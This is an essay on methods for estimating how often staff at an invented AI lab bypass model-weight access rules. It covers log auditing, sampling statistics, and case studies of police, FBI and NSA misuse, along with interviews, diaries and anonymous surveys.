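Some breaches set off no alarm because the system is supposed to allow the access. Suppose a researcher at the invented lab has permission to read a model's weights for safety tests. She reads them from an approved machine to run an experiment for a colleague, whose own request is still pending. The log entry looks the same as the ones from her safety tests, so to recognise the breach, someone has to find out why she read the weights.

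### Linking each access to a recorded reason

Hospitals give staff wide access to patient records because a doctor who cannot open a record may be unable to treat the patient, and because some medical students change departments every week. They look for misuse afterwards, often only when a patient complains or is famous. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed that software search the hospital's own database for a reason for each access.

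The software starts with a log entry, such as Dr Dave opening Alice's record, and looks for a chain of other records connecting Alice to Dave. The chain can be an appointment between the two, or an appointment between Alice and Dr Mike if Mike and Dave work in the same department. An appointment with an unrelated doctor does not count, because it would not explain why Dave opened the record. A general pattern, such as "the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record", is called an explanation template. The software suggests templates that explain many accesses, and administrators can approve these or write their own. People then need to review only the accesses that no template explains.

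Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Their basic templates covered appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person. These explained 90% of accesses, but mostly because the employee had opened the same record before. The other three templates explained only 11% of accesses in which an employee opened a record for the first time. Appointment records usually name the doctor but not the nurses who work with that doctor. The researchers therefore used software to group employees who tended to open the same patients' records, and counted an appointment with one member as an explanation for another member's access. This raised the share explained to over 94% on the day they used for testing.

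If that share held all week, about 270,000 accesses would still need human review. Many would probably be innocent. Nurses who help with intravenous lines, for example, work all over the hospital, and the data did not show why they had treated each patient.

An explained access can also be improper. The repeated-access template is the weakest, because once somebody has snooped on a record, it explains every later look at the same record. Grouping has a similar flaw, because colleagues who often look up the same patients out of curiosity could be mistaken for a team.

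The researchers had no names and could not check whether any access was proper, so they added an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With the groups they preferred, over 90% of the first-time accesses that the templates explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and X-ray records produced more explanations but lowered that share to 66%. Random pairs are probably easier to distinguish from ordinary work than real snooping, since a curious nurse may well look up a patient on her own ward.

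Other software flags accesses that look unusual. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a 2014 method that compared each employee's accesses with those of similar users. The results were promising, although the method ignored the time of day and the employee's affiliation. Flagging unusual accesses is poorly suited to detecting common workarounds, because a rule-breaking access does not look unusual if everyone on the team does the same.

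The invented lab could link reads of model weights to scheduled experiments, fault reports and approved requests. If these explained 94% of its 50,000 reads, 3,000 would remain, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. Those 3,000 might not include the read by the researcher who helped her colleague, because a safety test scheduled for the same evening would appear to explain it. So the lab also has to check some of the explained reads.

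### Judging a random sample

The lab lists every read in the quarter and has software pick a random sample to audit. For each read, a reviewer collects the stated purpose, any approval and the records of what the person did next. If the purpose is still unclear, the reviewer asks the person. A second reviewer judges the same read without seeing the first verdict. Some reads will be impossible to judge, and the lab should report how many instead of counting them as compliant.

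Suppose the reviewers check 300 randomly chosen reads and find no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance that all 300 comply is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The lab can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But a rate of 1% would mean 500 breaches a quarter, ten times the real number.

At the lab's true rate of 0.1%, an audit of 300 reads has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of finding no breaches, even while 24 people are breaking the rules. The lab would need to check about 3,000 reads to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

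| Reads checked | Chance of finding no breach at a true rate of 0.1% | Highest plausible rate if the sample is clean | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 1% | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 750 hours |

The third column uses a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of reads checked.

Even 3,000 reads give only a rough estimate. The lab would expect to find three breaches, and if it found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.3%, or from 10 to 150 breaches in the quarter. If reviewers also mistook just 0.5% of compliant reads for breaches, they would report about 15 false breaches along with the three real ones. The lab should therefore double-check every apparent breach before counting it.

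These calculations assume that the lab draws each read separately. Checking everything a few teams did would be easier, but then one person can distort the result. PCLOB, the US government's privacy oversight board, gives an example in a 2026 report on the FBI's searches of surveillance data. Justice Department lawyers usually measure the FBI's overall compliance by reviewing 20 to 30 field offices over short periods. From December 2023 to May 2024, they found that 5.29% of searches broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the figure would have been 1.61%.

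### Checking riskier reads more heavily

Sampling some reads more heavily makes sense when the lab can predict where breaches are likely or where one would do the most harm. Suppose the 3,000 unexplained reads contain 40 of the 50 breaches, and the 47,000 explained reads contain the other ten. The reviewers check one in five unexplained reads and one in 50 explained reads. A typical result would be:

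| | Reads | Checked | Breaches found | Reads each checked read represents | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | 3,000 | 600 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Explained | 47,000 | 940 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,540 | 8 | | 40 |

A simple random sample of 1,540 reads would probably have included only one or two breaches. The reviewers found eight because they deliberately chose many risky reads, so dividing eight by 1,540 gives a rate that is too high, 0.5%. The lab has to weight each breach by the number of reads it represents, which gives 40 breaches out of 50,000 reads, or 0.08%.

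The weights also make the estimate sensitive to chance. If the reviewers had found a single breach among the explained reads, the estimate would have risen from 40 to 90. They found none, but by the rule of three the explained reads could still contain about 150 breaches. The lab can reduce this uncertainty by checking more explained reads. If it skipped them, it would have no evidence about 94% of its reads. When the lab does not know which reads are risky, a simple random sample is better.

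### Police searches of driver records

Police in Minnesota can look up driver's licence records for their work, and they searched them more than 1.4 million times in a year, according to MPR News' *Auditor* (2013). The state legislature's auditor examined these searches in *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) and blamed inadequate controls and training for misuse.

The auditor checked the search log for suspicious patterns, namely officers searching for themselves, for people who shared their surname, or disproportionately for one sex. By this measure, more than half of the 11,000 police users had made questionable searches in the 2012 fiscal year, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). State records for the same year contained only 88 confirmed misusers, or 0.8% of users. The agency that runs the database had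 inquired about them, and their departments had investigated. Some had looked up a friend's address or information about relatives and co-workers. The state suspended 28 of the 88 and sent letters to 44, and their departments fired two, CBS News reported.

The true prevalence could be anywhere between these figures, or above them. The patterns can flag an officer called Johnson who needs to look up several unrelated Johnsons for ordinary work, but they miss an officer who looks up one neighbour with a different surname. The 88 are a minimum because the state did little monitoring that could have found others. The log alone could not show which of the questionable searches had a police purpose. Checking a random sample of them against case files would have given a better estimate.

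### FBI searches of surveillance data

The FBI's searches of Section 702 material get much closer review, since Justice Department lawyers check every search that the FBI labels as being about an American. They found 127 breaches in the year to April 2025. The most relevant here are 18 searches, or 0.2% of those checked, for which staff did not have enough facts to expect to find foreign intelligence.

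The lawyers cannot access the search systems themselves. Each week the FBI sends them logs, which they compare with the approvals and written reasons, and they contact the person who made the search if they need to know more. They depend heavily on the written reasons. Staff could originally pick a reason from a menu, but in 2021 the surveillance court questioned whether this amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI began requiring staff to explain in their own words. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, one employee labelled a search about an American as foreign to avoid writing an explanation, even though the search itself met the legal standard.

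The lawyers randomly sampled 498 searches with the foreign label from May and June 2024 and found four breaches, a rate of 0.8%. With so few breaches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2%.

The Inspector General relied on the lawyers' verdicts and did not judge individual searches again, so any mistakes the lawyers made in applying the rules would carry over into its figures. Neither office could review past uses of the contact filter because the system had not recorded them.

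In March 2026, *Section 702 By the Numbers* put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. That same month, the surveillance court issued an opinion that may contain less favorable findings. The opinion reportedly orders agencies to redesign their filter tools to follow the rules on searches about Americans (The American Prospect, 2026, citing The New York Times). It was still secret in late November, when EPIC sued for its release.

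### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 cases since January 2003 in which investigators had confirmed that someone intentionally misused the agency's surveillance powers. Two other investigations were still open, and the office was reviewing one further allegation.

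Most of the cases involved current or former partners, so they were misuse for private reasons rather than workarounds. In the case closest to a workaround, a service member searched a country's telephone numbers to help him learn its language.

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person reported it | 4 |
| An audit of search logs | 4 |
| A lie-detector test | 1 |
| A woman suspected that an employee was listening to her calls | 1 |
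| An agency or oversight office found it, by a method the letter does not specify | 2 |

Of the four who reported themselves, one did so shortly before a routine lie-detector test, another during such a test, and a third while under investigation for something else. The Center for Public Integrity counted five cases that began with an admission, probably because it included the one for which the letter mentions only a lie-detector test.

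Log audits could detect misuse quickly. One service member searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. But an employee who looked up his girlfriend's telephone number in 2004 went undetected until he reported it in 2011. Another employee targeted the telephone numbers of nine women over about five years, until one of them told a colleague of her suspicions.

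The letter lists twelve cases in a decade but gives no total for searches or for staff with access, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It also includes only misuse that somebody noticed or admitted, so it would omit an analyst who invented a convincing reason for a search and never told anyone.

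## Learning about workarounds from interviews, observation and diaries

Colleagues may know that an analyst invented the reason for a search, even if an auditor would accept it. Researchers can find out what staff know by interviewing them, working beside them or asking them to keep diaries.

### 118 interviews at a multinational

In their 2014 study, Kirlappos and colleagues used the term "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious staff devise for themselves when they think the official ones are unworkable. The company they studied invited all staff to take part through its email newsletter, and its chief information security officer promised that nobody would identify the participants or follow up on what they said. According to the consent form, the company would see only combined results. The researchers offered appointments to the first 120 people who replied and analysed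 118 interviews. The interviews lasted about 50 minutes each, and participants each received the equivalent of $40.

The interviewers asked people what they knew about the company's security policies and how the policies affected their work. They did not encourage anyone to confess to breaking a rule, but many people described times they had.

| What interviewees described | People | Example |
|---|---|---|
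| Security controls blocked their main task | 53 | Documents from outside the company could not get in |
| Security slowed their work | 47 | Copying files to an unencrypted USB drive was quicker than following the policy |
| They resorted to other non-prescribed practices when blocked | 43 | Asking a sender to disguise a file as another type |
| They devised their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 | Working through a colleague's account |
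| They wrote passwords down | 37 | Keeping a paper list of logins they rarely used |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 | A new team member borrowed logins for about four months |
| They kept working copies of files on their own laptops | 12 | The connection to the company network was too slow for large files |

Interviews can reveal workarounds that telemetry may miss, such as disguised files. One employee said that the first trick he had learned was to have the sender change the file's extension. A log would probably show an ordinary attachment. Once the security team knows the trick, it can look for files whose extensions do not match their contents.

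Interviewees also described precautions that a count of violations would miss. People who wrote passwords down generally protected the paper in some way, and 108 of the 118 said they actively protected the information they handled. Managers had a large say in what counted as careful. In 29 interviews, employees said their manager controlled who could see the team's data, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. One of them taught the team practices based on personal judgement. A security team that knew only the written policy would not know which rules these teams were following.

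### Why 13 people out of 118 is not a rate

Kirlappos and colleagues claim too much when they present their counts as an indication of how common each behaviour was in the company. Thirteen out of 118 is 11%, but we can't conclude from this that 11% of the staff had used a colleague's account.

The participants were volunteers who had quickly answered a newsletter. People annoyed by security may have been more eager to talk, while those with the most to hide may have stayed away. These effects would push the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was stronger.

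The interviewers did not ask everyone whether they had used a colleague's account, so the other 105 people's silence does not show that they never had. Some presumably hadn't, but others may have forgotten, kept quiet or spent their 50 minutes on other complaints. The study also set no limit on how long ago the borrowing could have happened, so a login borrowed years ago counted the same as one borrowed last week.

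Some of the 13 may have been describing someone else. The employee who told the story of the four-month wait was talking about a colleague who had joined the team. If several people from one team had told that story, the count would have risen even though no more borrowing had taken place.

Counts also depend on how a category is defined. In the energy-company study, an earlier analysis of interviews from this project, half of the employees had shared passwords. The later count of 13 (11%) covers only people who mentioned borrowed accounts as a response to slow access. The two figures do not contradict each other, but neither measures the prevalence of password sharing.

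The counts are still useful evidence that more than one person follows a practice. Slow access came up often enough to justify measuring how long staff wait for it. Kirlappos and colleagues later used surveys to check their interview findings, and the wider project included 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two organisations.

### What staff at the Dutch company did not know

Van Acken and colleagues interviewed 32 employees, for 20 to 35 minutes each, at the Dutch professional services company where staff had to type a reason before installing outside software. The researchers recruited people who had answered an anonymous survey and agreed to talk further. After 15 interviews they looked for gaps in their sample and recruited again, but nobody from the IT department took part. The results therefore cover employees' views of the approval process but not those of the people who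 ran it.

Staff could ask the company to approve a new tool through an online service desk, but few seem to have done so. One manager did not know who the IT department was and described a request as "a negotiation you need to win". If IT refused, he would have to do the client's work without the tool.

Many employees could not have said accurately whether they were breaking a rule. Only six of the 32 could define shadow IT, which is technology that staff use without their employer's approval, and 17 did not know the company's policy on it. Six believed they needed no unapproved tools because the company supplied everything, although some later mentioned such tools. If the interviewers had asked only "Do you use shadow IT?", these people would probably have answered no in good faith.

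Partway through an interview, one senior manager realised that the answers could be incriminating and remarked that this must be why the interview was anonymous. The manager thought people would "really get punished for this kind of stuff". Van Acken and colleagues interpret the manager's willingness to continue as a sign of trust. That is plausible, but the remark also suggests that the manager had agreed to the interview without fully understanding the risk. Someone who has just noticed a risk may answer more cautiously from then on, so an interviewer should explain it at the start, even if this makes some people less forthcoming.

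### How to run the interviews

The interviewer should be someone who cannot punish the interviewee and does not report to anyone who can. A line manager is a poor choice, particularly if the manager suggested the workaround. Outside researchers are more independent but need time to learn how the organisation works. At the Dutch company, one researcher was an intern and the others had no ties to the company. An AI lab may be reluctant to let outsiders hear how staff get around its controls. It could hire researchers under a confidentiality agreement and let them keep the notes, so its security team sees only a summary.

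An interview works best when it begins with the person's work. Van Acken and colleagues first asked about people's jobs and the software they needed, then explained what shadow IT meant and went through its main types. At the invented lab, an interviewer could ask a researcher to describe how she gets a model ready for a test, from finding the weights to running it. The interviewer can compare her account with the rules later, so she doesn't need to know which steps break them.

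People tend to answer general questions such as "Do you normally get approval?" by describing the rule. Questions about the last occasion work better, such as "When did you last have to wait for access to a model? What did you do?" A researcher might say that her request was still pending on Thursday evening, so a colleague loaded the weights for her. The interviewer can then ask who suggested this, how long the official route would have taken and whether it has happened before. If she waited for approval instead, that is also worth recording, because it shows how much compliance delayed her work.

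An interviewer's examples can steer the answers. Van Acken and colleagues sometimes named applications to keep the conversation going, and acknowledge that this may have influenced interviewees. An interviewer can reduce the problem by giving examples only after the person has run out of things to say, and by noting which answers came after them.

Afterwards, researchers code the transcripts, which means labelling each relevant passage, for example as "used another person's login". Two people should code some of the same transcripts separately, because one may label a passage "borrowed login" while the other labels it "help from a colleague". In the shadow security study, all three researchers coded ten interviews to agree on a set of labels, and one of them then coded the rest.

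Simple percentage agreement can make coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders each attach a label to a random 5% of passages. They would agree on about 90% of passages by chance, mostly because neither had used the label. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the coders would disagree on 9.5% of passages by chance, so an alpha above 0.9 requires them to disagree on fewer than 1%. Van Acken and colleagues refined their labels over six interviews until two researchers reached an alpha above 0.9. One of them then coded the remaining interviews and the other checked the results, with a third researcher to settle disputes. High agreement shows that the coders read the transcripts in the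 same way, but the interviewees may still not have told the truth.

### When to stop interviewing

Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. Kirlappos and colleagues took the first 120 volunteers and did not report a test for saturation. A fixed number of interviews is easier to plan, but it can leave a team or a rank unrepresented. A lab could set a minimum number for each team and then continue until, say, five interviews in a row produce no new kind of workaround.

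Even then, interviews may miss an uncommon workaround. Suppose six of the invented lab's 120 staff copy weights to a particular test machine. If the lab interviews 20 people chosen at random, there is a 33% chance that it interviews none of the six. With 40 interviews, the chance falls to 8%. If only three of the six would admit to the copying, 20 interviews would miss it 58% of the time.

Findings from one workplace may also miss workarounds used elsewhere. *“Shadow Security” as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2015) reports further practices of the same kind from interviews at a different organisation. A lab could use published lists as prompts late in an interview, but it should expect its own staff to have invented other workarounds.

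### Which promises an interviewer can keep

An interviewer knows who the participant is, so they cannot honestly promise anonymity, but they can make promises about what happens to the information. The shadow security researchers controlled the transcripts, so they could promise that the company would receive only combined results. The security chief's promise not to follow up depended instead on the company's restraint.

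An interviewer cannot safely promise that no court will ever demand the notes or that no colleague will recognise a quotation. At a lab where 120 people have access to weights, "a researcher on the night rota who tests biology models" might describe only one person. Asking about the last concrete occasion makes participants even easier to identify. If the notes mention a read from a spare machine on the Thursday before a release, the lab can look up the account in its logs. The interviewer should remove dates, machine names and unusual job details before anyone at the lab sees the material.

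Interviewers may also hear things they have to report. For example, a researcher might mention that a copy of the weights is still on her unencrypted laptop. The interviewer may be unwilling to leave the copy there, and the lab may be unable to secure it without finding out whose it is. The lab and the interviewer should agree beforehand on what the interviewer must report, and tell participants before the first question. Some people will then leave things out, but otherwise they would be answering under a promise of confidentiality that the interviewer might break.

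Van Acken and colleagues let participants remove material from their transcripts before analysis. Their consent form also asked separately for permission to quote people and to put the transcripts in a public archive. Participants could therefore take part without agreeing to let their coworkers read the whole conversation.

### Working alongside staff

In interviews, people often leave out things they no longer notice. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, 2014) mentions two researchers who camped with owners of recreational vehicles and found that most never used the onboard shower. They preferred the campsite's showers and used their own as an extra closet. If an interviewer had asked what they wanted from a shower, they might well have talked about water pressure without mentioning that they didn't use theirs.

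Sundaramurthy and colleagues applied the same method to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Earlier researchers had relied largely on interviews, but analysts are busy and stressed, and they limit what they tell researchers they do not yet trust. Much of their knowledge is also unwritten. The researchers therefore placed three students as working analysts for more than two months, one at a university and one at each of two companies. An anthropologist advised them. The students kept a daily journal of incidents and conversations, recording facts rather than opinions, and discussed their notes with the research team every week.

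The researchers saw in detail how analysts at two companies handled alerts. At one company, an analyst who could not resolve an alert within three minutes passed it to a colleague for closer study. At the other, software closed certain minor alerts if no analyst had taken them within seven days. This was official practice, so it was not a workaround, but counting every closed alert as examined by a person would overestimate how much checking took place.

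One of the three centres measured analysts by the number of alerts they processed and the time they spent on each. Sundaramurthy and colleagues object that some incidents take much longer than others. Analysts measured this way might also close difficult cases too early, although the students did not report seeing this. An observer who stayed longer could watch for it, but an interviewer would learn of it only if somebody admitted it.

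The students did not count workarounds, and three workplaces cannot represent all security teams. *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, a summary of the project, reports that the fieldwork later grew to four years and covered two academic and three corporate centres. In his thesis, Sundaramurthy proposed using long-term observation to study ordinary computer users as well as security staff.

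Observation can produce an event rate if the act is common and visible. Researchers who watched nurses give medicine in Dutch hospitals could count both the workarounds and the occasions for them. Breaches of weight-access rules are much rarer. If an observer spent a quarter beside one randomly chosen member of the invented lab's staff, there would be an 80% chance that the person broke no rule in that time. The observer would probably learn more by watching how people request access, how long they wait and whom they ask for help.

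An observer who works as a colleague also faces awkward choices. If the rest of the team shares a login, she has to join in, refuse and stand out, or report people who had begun to trust her. People may behave differently while she is there. The lab should decide in advance which rules she must follow, and should tell her colleagues that she is doing research.

### Keeping a diary

A diary covers a period when no researcher is present and relies less on memory than an interview does. In their *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked staff at NIST to record every time they had to prove their identity to a person or a computer. Twenty-three volunteers kept the diary for 24 hours and recorded 528 events, an average of 23 each. For each event, they noted the time, place, device, any memory aid they used, any problem they had and how frustrated they felt. Within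 a month, the researchers interviewed 22 of the volunteers, using the diaries to prompt their memories.

Diaries and interviews gave noticeably different pictures of how the same people managed their passwords:

| Memory aid | People who recorded it in diaries | People who mentioned it in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Password stored in a browser or other program, with nothing memorised | 12 | 3 |
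| Fixed stem, with other parts of the password varied | 1 | 5 |
| Same password wherever possible | 0 | 2 |

The interviewers asked what "tricks" people used to make logging in easier. Someone whose browser fills in a password automatically may not think of this as a trick, but will notice it when describing that login on a form. Password reuse is easier to miss in a diary, because it only shows up across several logins. If Steves and colleagues had used only one method, they would have badly misjudged how common these habits were.

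Not all of these habits broke a rule. NIST, for example, allowed staff to write passwords down if they kept them safe, so the 16 people who recorded passwords on paper or in a file were not necessarily using a workaround. The diary form had no question about whether each person had followed the policy, so a lab that wanted to count breaches would need to add one or check the answers against its rules.

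The interviews also uncovered logins that people had avoided, which a diary of logins would not record. NIST's computers locked after 15 minutes without use, and some people moved the mouse to stop them from locking or worked on paper instead. Others saved up tasks so they only had to log in once, or put off evening work because connecting from home took too long.

The diaries also missed events. Twenty people recorded events on NIST's campus, where everyone had to show identification at the gate, but seven left out the gate check. The diary's sensitivity for this event was therefore 65% (13 of 20). Nobody had a reason to hide a routine identity check, so these people probably forgot it or did not realise that it counted. People do have reasons to hide rule-breaking, so a diary might be even less sensitive to it. A lab can use a harmless event it already knows about to test how completely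 people fill in their diaries, but this would not show that they report workarounds equally well.

Another participant recorded unlocking a car, which the NIST researchers excluded because a car key does not prove who is holding it. For *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson gave 26 people a wearable digital diary and counted car keys. On average, a quarter of their participants' authentications used a physical object such as a key or a badge. The NIST average of 23 events is therefore not directly comparable with a total from their study, even if every participant kept a perfect diary.

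NIST's volunteers handed in paper diaries in unmarked envelopes because some of the researchers worked for the same agency. The envelopes could hide a diary's owner from passing colleagues, but the research team still had to match diaries to people for the interviews. Steves and colleagues found participants cautious about criticising security and suggest that running the study internally may have contributed. Several participants also feared that the IT department would ban their ways of coping if it found out.

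A diary of rule-breaking would be risky for staff to keep, since the lab could use it as evidence against them if it obtained it. It would also contain few breaches. If 23 of the invented lab's 120 staff kept a diary for one week, together they would make, on average, less than one of the quarter's 50 rule-breaking reads. The lab could instead ask them to record every time a control delayed them, how long the delay lasted and whether they finished the task. These entries are safer to keep and would show which controls take up the most time. Interviewers could then ask what people usually do when they cannot wait.

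## Asking staff in anonymous surveys

Interviews and diaries take so much time per person that few people take part. With a survey, the invented lab could ask all 120 of its staff the same questions in one morning. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, recommends surveys for things that nobody can observe directly, such as whether people intend to comply, provided that researchers can define and reach the population. The lab can easily reach everyone who may read weights because it has a list of them, but getting most of them to reply, and to reply honestly, is harder.

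### Writing the questions

If the lab asks, "Do you comply with the weight-access policy?", a careful person who has never read the policy will probably say yes. *Response biases in policy compliance research* (Kurowski, 2019) tested standard compliance questions on 54 people and compared the results with those from a set of scenarios. The standard questions also classed people as compliant if they behaved securely for reasons unrelated to the policy. Such people may sincerely think they follow a policy they are breaking.

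A better question names an act and a period: "Between 1 January and 31 March, did you load model weights on a machine that was not on the approved list?" This matches the definition the lab uses for its logs, and people can answer yes without describing themselves as rule-breakers. The question should tell people to leave out anything covered by an approved exception. It should also cover only one act, because a yes to "Did you share or borrow a login?" could mean either. To measure prevalence, the lab only needs to know whether people did something last quarter, which they can probably remember more reliably than how often they did it.

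The answer options could be "yes", "no", "not sure" and "I did not load any weights". Without the last one, people who had no opportunity to break the rule would answer "no", and the lab could not tell them from people who had followed it. *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior* (Sawaya, Lu and colleagues, 2024) let people choose "not applicable" when a statement about security habits did not apply to them or they did not understand it. Taking these answers into account helped predict what people actually did.

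The lab should test its questions before sending them out. At the Dutch professional services company, van Acken and colleagues ran three rounds of tests with two new people each, then compared the two most promising versions of their survey. The lab could also ask testers to think aloud as they answer, which shows where they misread a question. It could recruit testers from staff who work near the weights but have no access to them, so that the 120 don't see the questions before the real survey.

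### Anonymous or confidential

In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect an answer to a person, while in a confidential one, the researchers can but promise not to tell the employer. A confidential survey lets them compare someone's answers with the logs, send reminders only to people who have not replied, and follow the same people from one quarter to the next. It also creates a record of who admitted to breaking rules, which a manager or a court might demand. For direct questions about breaking weight-access rules, an anonymous survey is therefore usually the better choice.

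Survey software can undo anonymity by storing each person's network address, reply time or personal link. Van Acken and colleagues set theirs not to record network addresses, but they needed email addresses because they offered prizes and looked for interview volunteers. A lab that needs email addresses should collect them on a separate form. To stop anyone from answering twice, it can hand out single-use codes from a shuffled pile without recording who took which.

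Staff may also worry about consequences for their team. For *When technology is not enough* (2025), researchers surveyed staff at a safety-critical industrial organisation and promised not to link answers to individuals or their units in any evaluation. Without the promise about units, a manager could still interrogate the team with the worst results, even if the survey was anonymous.

### How background questions identify people

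Surveys often end with a few questions about the respondent, and the answers can identify people in a small group. Suppose the lab asks its 120 staff for their team, rank and length of service, with six teams, five ranks and four bands of service. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible combinations. If the staff were spread over the combinations at random, about 44 of them would have a combination that nobody else shared.

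Real staff are not spread at random. Many will be junior people who joined recently, so senior people will be easier to identify. At the Dutch company, 15% of the survey's participants were managers. At that rate, a team of 20 would have three managers, and if only one of them had worked at the lab for more than five years, anyone who knew the team could pick out her answers.

*Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026), a survey of a global organisation, asked about contract type (four options), working pattern (three), how the person was recruited (four) and whether they were a line manager. Those questions alone allow 96 combinations of answers, before counting gender and length of service. A lab with 120 staff can't ask all this without putting anonymity at risk, though a very large employer may be able to.

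The lab should ask only for details it will use. If it needs to compare teams, it could drop rank and ask whether people have worked there for more or less than two years, which leaves 12 combinations with an average of ten people in each. It could also withhold results for groups of fewer than ten, though this doesn't fully protect respondents. If the lab reports nine admissions overall and eight across five of the teams, readers can work out that the sixth team had one. And if all ten people in a group admit to the same workaround, readers can tell from the published total that each of them broke the rules.

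Van Acken and colleagues published only combined results. They also slightly altered the company's own department percentages so that readers could not use them to identify the company.

### Asking what people would do

Some researchers describe an invented employee with a problem and ask what that person should do, so that staff don't have to confess to anything themselves. In *Productive Security*, Beautement, Becker and colleagues (2016) developed a way to do this on a large scale at a multinational. They turned conflicts that staff had described in interviews into survey questions. The answers showed important differences between groups of employees, and the company used the work to set policy.

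*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analysed 608 responses to a survey of this type. Each person received three or four scenarios, selected according to details such as their role. Several interviewees had described and justified each answer, and every answer involved some non-compliance or drawback, so participants had no obviously virtuous answer to choose.

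In one scenario in Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, an employee is going away and has trouble delegating the job of granting access to files. Of the 865 people who answered, 53% would leave the password with a trusted member of the department, 18% would leave it with a temporary secretary, 22% would hand out logins meant for temporary workers, and 7% would give the whole department access. As with the file-sharing scenario at the energy company, these percentages show which answer people preferred, not how many break a rule. The company could conclude that it needed a proper way to delegate this job, and that most staff would rather trust one person than open the files to everyone.

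A comment box can reveal what the fixed answers leave out. In the survey of 608 people, 267 added comments. One person wanted the option of reporting a faulty connection and waiting for the repair, however urgent the work. Another explained that teams shared logins to certain systems as "best practice" because individual logins might not work. Comments are a poor guide to how common such workarounds are, though, because people whose answers suggested that they relied on their own solutions were more likely to comment (43%) than those who relied on official systems (25%).

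Scenarios also fail if staff don't recognise them. In *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys*, Becker, Parkin and Sasse checked this at two organisations by having participants score how appropriate each scenario was and how severe each answer was. They collected 5,196 scores at the first organisation and 1,824 at the second. Two people also coded the written comments to test whether the survey had put participants in the right groups.

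Staff at the second organisation found their scenarios more recognisable, which suggests that the researchers had become better at writing them. However, the comments cast doubt on some of the groupings, and the answer options at the second organisation varied more in severity, which matters because people may choose a mild answer over the one closest to their habits. An AI lab could add a simpler check by asking after each scenario, "Did your team face a problem like this last quarter?" The lab would then learn how often the conflict arises without asking anyone how they resolved it.

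### Unapproved software at the Dutch company

Van Acken and colleagues asked employees directly about their own use of unapproved technology. In April and May 2023 they invited 2,000 employees through mailing lists and advertised the survey on flyers in the offices. Of the 638 people who began the survey, 458 finished. The researchers removed eight whose completion times were unusual and analysed the remaining 450.

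The survey's 450 participants answered questions about specific types of technology in specific situations. The table shows the share who reported using at least one unapproved tool of each type.

| Situation | Tools they had made themselves | Applications they had installed | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client projects | 20% | 64% | 28% |
| General work tasks | 12% | 46% | 19% |
| Personal use | 10% | 52% | 48% |

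In addition, 24% reported using private devices or personal email. One person could use several types of tool, so adding the percentages together would count some people more than once. We can say only that at least 64% of participants had used something unapproved for client work.

Personal use was implicitly allowed, so the last row mostly describes permitted behaviour. The first two rows are closer to a count of workarounds, but the researchers do not say what period they cover. Some support staff, who mainly do internal work, also answered the questions about client projects, which suggests they misunderstood the questions or were not paying attention.

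The survey also showed some differences between ranks. For example, senior managers used more unapproved conferencing tools on client projects than junior employees did, which is plausible because senior managers deal with clients more often. But the researchers tested each kind of tool, situation and group separately. With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if no real differences exist, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

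### Staff who do not reply

More than three-quarters of the invited employees at the Dutch company did not reply to the survey. If their answers would have differed from those of the employees who did, the percentages will be wrong. This error is called non-response bias.

The invented lab would have the same problem even with a much higher response rate. Suppose 84 of its 120 staff reply and nine of them (10.7%) admit to a workaround. Prevalence among all staff is 7.5% (9 of 120) if none of the other 36 people used a workaround, and 37.5% (45 of 120) if all of them did. This gap of 30 percentage points equals the share of staff who did not reply, so with 108 replies it would shrink to ten points.

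Even these limits assume that everybody who replied told the truth. The lab's real prevalence is 20%, or 24 people, and the survey could have missed the other 15 in quite different ways:

| | Used a workaround and admitted it | Used one but denied it | Used one and did not reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replied was honest | 9 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| Some people denied it | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |

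In the first case, the lab should try to get more replies. More replies would help less in the second case, because almost half of the rule-breakers who replied denied it. The survey results look identical in both cases. If people may lie, the lab can conclude only that at least nine people broke a rule, and even that assumes nobody admitted to something they had not done.

If all 450 participants in the Dutch survey came from the 2,000 people invited, the same calculation puts the share of those invited who had installed unapproved applications for client work between 14% and 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the survey results.

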